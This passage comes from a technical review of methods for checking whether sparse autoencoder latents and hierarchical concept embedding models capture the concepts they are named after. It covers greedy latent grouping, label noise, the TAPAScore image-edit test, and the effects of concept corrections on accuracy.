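Matching every bank label to a single latent also works badly if the SAE has spread a concept over several. In Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the matching procedure can combine latents. It treats a concept as present if any latent in a small group is active, and it builds the group greedily:

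1. Pick the latent that best fits the label, using a version of F1 that gives precision more weight.
2. Remove the images on which that latent is active from the list of positives still to find.
3. Pick the latent that best fits the remaining positives and add it to the group.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves the group's F1 for the whole label, or when the group has reached a set size, usually three.

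Suppose there are 200 red apples. One latent is active on 95 of them, mostly whole ones, and on five other images, for an F1 of 0.63. A second is active on 60 sliced red apples and no other images. Together they have 155 hits and five false alarms, which raises F1 to 0.86. A third latent would add 30 more red apples and 70 more false alarms, lowering F1 to 0.80, so the procedure stops at two. Scored separately by ROC-AUC on the fruit images, the first latent would pass the 0.7 cut-off with 0.74 and the second would fail with 0.65. Hill and colleagues' rule would therefore keep only the first, and a model trained under that rule would learn to treat sliced red apples as something else.

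Klotz and colleagues tested this on SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, using CUB's 312 attributes and the 80 object labels of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did for all four types of SAE. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the CUB attributes needed five or fewer. Removing the images already covered was important, because taking the ten latents with the best individual scores tended to pick near-duplicates and collect their false alarms. For one Matryoshka SAE on COCO, F1 exceeded the baseline by an average of 0.08 with that method and 0.34 with the greedy procedure.

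Their baseline is an SAE with random weights, matched in the same way. They subtract its average F1 from the trained SAE's. Random SAEs scored higher as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both encoders and both datasets, because there were more latents to choose from. Concept splitting uses three times as many latents as the largest of these dictionaries, so its own random baseline is likely to be substantial.

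Larger dictionaries didn't always help trained SAEs either. On CUB with CLIP embeddings, the score above the baseline peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK, the type that Hill and colleagues use, and at 256 for Matryoshka SAEs. TopK SAEs improved up to 2,048. On COCO, which has more images and more varied scenes, BatchTopK stayed level or kept improving. Klotz and colleagues suspect overfitting on CUB, because the larger BatchTopK dictionaries also reconstructed test images less well. With only a few thousand images, it therefore makes sense to try splitting a concept with dictionaries of a few hundred latents before one of 12,288.

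All the SAEs scored well below a supervised linear probe on the same embeddings. The embeddings held more information about the labelled attributes than the latents recovered, even when the latents were grouped.

### When the labels mislead

A score can be low because the labels are wrong. Klotz and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated the latents matched to "striped breast" in CUB. The birds did have striped breasts, but some were labelled otherwise. For "orange upperparts", most of the images showed birds with orange underparts, so the latents had captured the colour but not its place on the body.

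Hill and colleagues' bank for CUB uses Koh and colleagues' majority vote, which gives all birds of a species the same labels. Where a bird's colour differs from what is typical of its species, a latent that tracks the colour visible in each photograph would therefore score worse than one that groups whole species by colour. AwA2 assigns attributes to whole kinds of animal, so "has claws" counts as present even when the claws are out of sight. On both datasets, the scores partly reflect species recognition, which the CEM had already learned.

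The bank also contains only concepts that somebody expected. PseudoKitchens has no label for "sliced apple", so a latent for that concept drops out, however consistent its images are. An unmatched latent may therefore still be meaningful, and the protocol cannot be used to show that the method has discovered something new.

High scores can also mislead if a latent's few errors follow a pattern. *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024), a forerunner of concept splitting that used clustering, describes a discovered concept that matched "the second digit is 1". Surprisingly few of the images with that label had 0 as the first digit, so the concept apparently meant something like "the second digit is 1 and the first is probably not 0". Even a latent that missed every image with a first digit of 0 would be active on six-sevenths of the images with a second digit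 of 1. With no false alarms, its ROC-AUC would be 0.93 and its F1 0.92. Both scores reflect the number of errors but not where they occur, which a table of the misses by first digit would show.

Some errors don't show up in any comparison with labels. A latent matched to the third variety of apple in PseudoKitchens-2 could, like the probe discussed earlier, detect the baking ingredients in apple crumble instead of the apple. If 60% of fruit salads and smoothies contain apples, with one of the five varieties picked at random each time, about 81% of the images with the third variety are crumbles. A latent that is active on all crumbles and nothing else would then have a ROC-AUC of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.89. The test images follow the same recipes, so it would score just as well on them. Only images that break the recipe could show the difference, which is why Klotz and colleagues then edit single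 attributes in their photographs.

### A better procedure

Most of the weaknesses in the matching protocol have simple remedies. To check the splitting of "contains fruit" against a bank of finer labels:

1. Write down the bank labels before looking at any latent, and keep only images that contain fruit. Score negative sub-concepts separately, on the images without fruit.
2. Divide the images into two halves, one for matching and one for scoring.
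3. On the first half, find the best group of up to three latents for each label by F1, using the greedy procedure.
4. On the second half, report precision, recall and F1 for the same groups. Do this for every label, including those with no good match, and state how many labels failed.
5. Put three reference values next to each F1: a latent that is active on all fruit images, the best group from an untrained SAE of the same size, and a supervised probe.
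6. Break the errors down by the other labels, such as recipe, kitchen layout and the other fruits in the picture.
7. Repeat the splitting with several seeds and dictionary sizes.
8. If a HiCEM is to learn the new labels, score its predictions separately from the latents, and include its own probability for "contains fruit" as a baseline.

When there is no ready-made bank, a partial one is often enough. For the loosely related latent in the earlier example, someone could label all 490 active images and find the 110 red apples, which gives the precision exactly. Recall takes more work because the missed red apples are scattered among 3,510 inactive fruit images. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about 26 images with a red apple, which implies roughly 90 misses in total, with a plausible range of 60 to 134. Recall would then be between 45% and 65%. This takes 1,490 judgements instead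 of 4,000, and the 1,000 inactive images can be reused for other latents under the same parent, as long as the labeller records every fruit and variety in view.

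## Testing a meaning by intervention

Suppose nearly all the red apples in a collection of photographs lie in a wooden bowl and the green ones lie on the worktop. A latent that responds to the bowl would match the label "red apple" almost perfectly. Klotz and colleagues found a similar case in COCO, where the latent that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball.

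*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small artificial network whose true features are known, and an SAE whose directions all match those features. Even then, the encoder could fail to activate a latent when its feature is present. The paper addresses this by deliberately changing something and observing the effect.

With concept splitting, we can intervene on either the image or the model's prediction of a sub-concept. Replacing a red apple in the image with a green one should switch off a "red apple" latent. Correcting the model's prediction of "red apple" should change its answer to the task if it uses that sub-concept.

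### Pairs of images that differ in one thing

Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs for the first kind of test. In synCUB, each pair shows the same bird before and after one attribute is changed, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. They gave the image generator Flux2 the original photograph and a second one showing the desired attribute, with instructions to change nothing else. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs, covering 43 attributes.

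For synCOCO, the generator removed one kind of object from an everyday scene, for example every umbrella. Klotz and colleagues didn't add objects, because a car inserted where a table had stood would look absurd. They generated 9,000 pairs and kept 2,534, each checked by a person.

Their measure, TAPAScore (targeted attribute perturbation alignment score), uses the groups of latents that best matched each label on the original photographs. Let $z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active before the edit and 0 if not, and let $\hat{z}_i$ be the same after the edit. For the group $I_{\text{add}}$ that matches the added attribute and the group $I_{\text{rem}}$ that matches the removed one,

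$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i$$

Because of the maximum, a group counts as active if any of its latents is active. TAPAScore is the average of $\delta_{\text{add}}$ over all pairs minus the average of $\delta_{\text{rem}}$. It can reach 2 on synCUB but only 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added.

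Here is an invented pair in which an editor turns the red apple in a bowl green:

| Latent | Matched label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | green apple | 0 | 1 |
| G2 | green apple | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | red apple | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | red apple | 1 | 1 |

The "green apple" group becomes active, so $\delta_{\text{add}} = 1 - 0 = 1$. The "red apple" group stays active because R2 responds to the bowl, so $\delta_{\text{rem}} = 1 - 1 = 0$. The pair contributes $1 - 0 = 1$. Without R2 in the group, $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ would be −1 and the pair would contribute the maximum of 2.

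However, $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ is also zero when the "red apple" group is inactive on both images. In that case, the group misses red apples rather than confusing them with bowls. Counting the pairs on which the group was initially active would distinguish the two faults.

### Better matches, worse responses

SAEs with random weights had TAPAScores near zero on both datasets, as did random activations. Three older interpretability scores did not reliably separate trained from untrained SAEs, and one was higher for the untrained SAE.

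Label matching and TAPAScore were often highest at different dictionary sizes. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of CUB, TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply while label matching was still improving. On COCO, TAPAScore fell for both TopK and BatchTopK above about 1,000 latents, although label matching remained good. The two measures rose and fell together for BatchTopK on CUB. TAPAScore declined less with DINOv2 embeddings.

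One likely reason for the disagreement is that larger dictionaries produce chance matches, which an edit breaks. It is therefore even more important to test a good match in Hill and colleagues' much larger dictionary with an edit.

### What the edits have to get right

The test assumes that each edit makes the intended change and no other. For synCUB, a program compared the edits with the labels, and people reviewed only the pairs it flagged. When Klotz and colleagues rechecked a sample without knowing which pairs the program had flagged, they rejected about one in ten of those it had passed.

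They also measured how often groups matched to other attributes switched on or off, and found rates of 21% on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider this low, but 21% is a lot for pairs meant to differ in one attribute. Some of this switching may be legitimate, because CUB labels overlap and a new breast colour also changes the colour of the underparts. Random switching in both directions cancels out in the average, so it can't explain a high TAPAScore, but it does make any single pair weak evidence.

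A latent can also fail the test because the image encoder missed the change. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which synCUB is based, uses generated pictures of familiar birds with one unfamiliar attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that Hill and colleagues use, picked the new attribute from a list of alternatives 45.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. In 27% of cases, it picked the bird's usual attribute.

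Concept embedding models (CEMs) had a similar problem. A CEM trained on CUB detected the new attribute in 45.7% of the pictures, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing, although it was right about the same attributes 78% of the time on ordinary test photographs. Bader and colleagues conclude that such models infer attributes from the species they recognise. If a CEM's parent concept depends on the species, its sub-concepts may too.

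### Rendering the same kitchen four times

When Klotz and colleagues' test is applied to concept splitting, the edit has to leave the parent concept present. Otherwise, every positive sub-concept gets the label 0, and even a latent for the bowl would pass. Replacing a red apple with a green one avoids this problem.

PseudoKitchens makes such edits possible without an image generator. Hill and colleagues saved the objects, lighting and camera position of every scene, so anyone can render the same kitchen again with one object exchanged. This could settle whether a latent that matches the third variety of apple in PseudoKitchens-2 really responds to the apple or to the other ingredients of apple crumble. Four versions of each kitchen are enough:

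| Version | Responds to the third variety | Responds to flour, sugar and butter | Responds only to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third variety, with flour, sugar and butter | active | active | active |
| Another variety, with flour, sugar and butter | inactive | active | inactive |
| Third variety alone | active | inactive | inactive |
| Another variety alone | inactive | inactive | inactive |

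All four versions contain an apple, so the parent is present in each. Generating four versions of 500 kitchens would take about five and a half hours on one graphics card, at about ten seconds per image. Hill and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

### How a hierarchical model uses sub-concepts

The second test corrects the hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM) and leaves the image unchanged. HiCEM is trained on the discovered labels, so the test provides only indirect evidence about the SAE's latents.

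A HiCEM starts like a CEM, with a positive and a negative embedding for each parent concept, but these are only preliminary. For each positive sub-concept $j$ of parent $i$, a small layer turns the preliminary positive embedding into a separate sub-concept embedding $\mathbf{c}_{ij}^+$. A shared scoring function reads that embedding and outputs the probability $p_{ij}^+$ that the sub-concept is present. The parent's final positive embedding is the weighted mixture

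$$\mathbf{c}_i^+ = \sum_j p_{ij}^+\,\mathbf{c}_{ij}^+$$

The model also needs a probability for the parent. It takes the highest sub-concept probability, using a soft maximum because training requires a smooth function:

$$p_i^+ = \sum_j w_j\,p_{ij}^+, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{200\,p_{ij}^+}}{\sum_l e^{200\,p_{il}^+}}$$

The factor of 200 gives nearly all the weight to the largest value, so for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the result is 0.7 to many decimal places. Negative sub-concepts go through the same steps and produce $\mathbf{c}_i^-$ and $p_i^-$. The parent's probability is the average of two estimates, $p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i^+ + 1 - p_i^-)$. The model then weights $\mathbf{c}_i^+$ by $p_i$ and $\mathbf{c}_i^-$ by $1 - p_i$, as a CEM does.

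This design assumes that a parent concept is present only if one of its listed sub-concepts is. Suppose the only sub-concepts listed for "fruit" are "apple" and "pear", but the picture shows an orange. If the model correctly gives both a probability near 0, and $p_i^-$ is also near 0, the probability of "fruit" is 0.5. In practice the assumption seems to do little harm, since the ROC-AUC for the parent concepts was at most 0.02 below the CEM's on every dataset.

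### One correction, step by step

A person can correct a sub-concept by marking it absent or present. Marking it absent sets its probability to 0. Marking it present sets its probability to 1, sets all its siblings' probabilities to 0, and makes the parent present, so the parent's embedding becomes exactly $\mathbf{c}_{ij}^+$.

Take an invented model with two numbers per embedding. "Apple" has the embedding $(2, 1)$, "pear" has $(-1, 2)$ and the negative embedding of "fruit" is $(0, -1)$, with $p^- = 0.1$. The first number is the score for apple pie and the second the score for pear tart. The picture shows an apple, but the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.2 and "pear" 0.7. The positive embedding is

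$$0.2\,(2, 1) + 0.7\,(-1, 2) = (-0.3,\ 1.6)$$

and the probability of "fruit" is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.8$. The final embedding is therefore $0.8\,(-0.3, 1.6) + 0.2\,(0, -1) = (-0.24, 1.08)$, and the model answers "pear tart". The table shows the effect of each possible correction, assuming that the model recalculates the parent after "pear" is set to absent.

| Correction | Probability of "fruit" | Final embedding | Answer |
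|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | (−0.24, 1.08) | pear tart |
| "Pear" is absent | 0.55 | (0.22, −0.34) | apple pie |
| "Apple" is present | 1 | (2, 1) | apple pie |

Both corrections fix the answer, but ruling out the pear also lowers the model's probability for "fruit". If "apple" had started at 0.05, that probability would have dropped below one half.

The rule for "present" fails when the bowl holds an apple and a pear. With both probabilities at 1, the embedding should be $(2, 1) + (-1, 2) = (1, 3)$. Setting "apple" to present gives $(2, 1)$, which deletes the pear, and then setting "pear" to present gives $(-1, 2)$, which deletes the apple. The rule suits digits, but 26 of the 31 possible fruit salads in PseudoKitchens contain more than one kind of fruit.

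Deep-HiCEM, which Hill and colleagues designed for two-level splitting, is better suited to such cases. Each sub-concept has its own positive and negative embeddings and can have sub-concepts in turn. The model mixes each pair of embeddings, joins the mixtures of all the siblings and compresses them into the parent's embedding, so "apple" and "pear" can both be present. It also computes the parent's probability directly from the preliminary embeddings, so it can handle an orange, which is neither.

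### Accuracy before any correction

Rebuilding a CEM as a HiCEM lowers accuracy on the main task by at most about two percentage points. The table shows mean accuracy on test images over three runs, except for ImageNet, which has only one run.

| Dataset | No concept labels | CEM | HiCEM | Deep-HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 94% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| SHAPES | 89% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| CUB | 80% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
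| AwA2 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| PseudoKitchens | 67% | 66% | 65% | – |
| PseudoKitchens-2 | 63% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| ImageNet | 77% | 79% | 78% | – |

On CUB, an ordinary CEM trained on the same discovered labels reached 79%, five points more than the HiCEM, so the loss seems to come from the hierarchical design rather than the labels.

### What corrections did

To measure the effect of corrections, Hill and colleagues set discovered sub-concepts to the true values of their matching labels in the concept bank and recorded how task accuracy changed. Accuracy usually rose, but correcting some sub-concepts had no effect, and correcting others lowered it slightly. Corrections could also lower accuracy in the control HiCEM, which had no labels for its sub-concepts.

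On CUB and PseudoKitchens, corrections raised accuracy more in the HiCEM than in the CEM with the same discovered labels. Hill and colleagues see this as support for the hierarchical design. On CUB, however, the HiCEM started five points lower, so part of its larger gain may have only made up that difference.

Setting "apple" to present also sets "fruit" to present, so some of the gain may come from correcting the parent. To find out how much, one could correct every parent first and then measure the additional gain from correcting the sub-concepts.

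A further control would be to shuffle the labels among the concepts, as *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does for a model that classifies images through named concepts. Raising the values of the concepts labelled as present increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. With shuffled labels and the same number of concepts raised per image, accuracy was 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB, so the gain depended on raising the right concepts. In a HiCEM, the labels should be shuffled among the sub-concepts of one parent, so that the parent's own correction stays the same.

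People may benefit less than these experiments suggest. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants corrected two or three concepts on average. The concept predictions mostly became more accurate, but the task predictions mostly did not.

### Why some corrections hurt

Accuracy dropped most clearly when Hill and colleagues corrected sub-concepts of the Deep-HiCEM on PseudoKitchens-2. They suspect that the discovered labels were inaccurate or biased, and leave the question to future work. *V-CEM* (2025) gives a related explanation for slight drops in some bottleneck models, whose concept predictions were only about 80% accurate.

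Inaccuracy and bias are different faults, and there is some evidence on the first. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a random share of the concept labels in CUB before training, then corrected every concept at test time:

| Labels flipped | Task accuracy before correction | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 99.8% |
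| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

These errors are severe. If a concept is present in 5% of images, flipping 20% of its labels leaves only 17% of the positive labels correct. Corrections still raised accuracy greatly. Random errors made the corrections less effective but not harmful, at least in an ordinary bottleneck model where every concept is corrected.

Bias is therefore the more plausible half of Hill and colleagues' hypothesis. If the discovered label for the third variety of apple is really a label for flour, sugar and butter, the model learns a sub-concept embedding that points towards apple crumble. When someone then corrects the label on an image of a fruit salad containing the third variety, "present" is the true value, but it pushes the model towards crumble, which is the wrong recipe.

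An experiment could separate the possible causes:

1. Train the same Deep-HiCEM on the true labels from the concept bank. If corrections still lower accuracy, the discovered labels are not the main cause, and the architecture or the correction rule deserves a closer look.
2. If corrections now help, add random errors to the true labels until they are as inaccurate as the discovered ones.
3. In a third model, add the same number of errors, but concentrate them on images with particular other ingredients.

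If only the third model reproduces the drops, bias is the cause. Another check would keep the discovered labels and change the training. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a training objective that makes both predictions and corrections less sensitive to randomly flipped labels. If random label errors cause the drops, this objective should reduce them.

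### Useful under the wrong name

The same biased sub-concept could also raise accuracy. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 81% of the images with the third variety of apple are crumbles, so setting "third variety" to present usually pushes the model towards the right recipe. If the model had been getting many crumbles wrong, its average accuracy would improve, even though the sub-concept represents flour, sugar and butter rather than the variety of apple it is named after.

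Even when a sub-concept is named correctly, correcting its value may not improve the task prediction. A fruit salad may contain any fruit, so changing "pear" to "apple" may not affect the recipe even if the model represents both perfectly. A correction that improves the prediction shows that the task predictor uses the sub-concept, but one that doesn't may only mean that this task doesn't need it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) therefore calls a feature causal only with respect to a particular predictor, and only after it has passed separate tests of what it represents.

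For a HiCEM, the four versions of each kitchen could serve as that separate test. If the model's probability for "third variety" changes with the apple across the versions, that is some evidence that the name is right. If it changes with the flour instead, the name is wrong, however much the corrections help.
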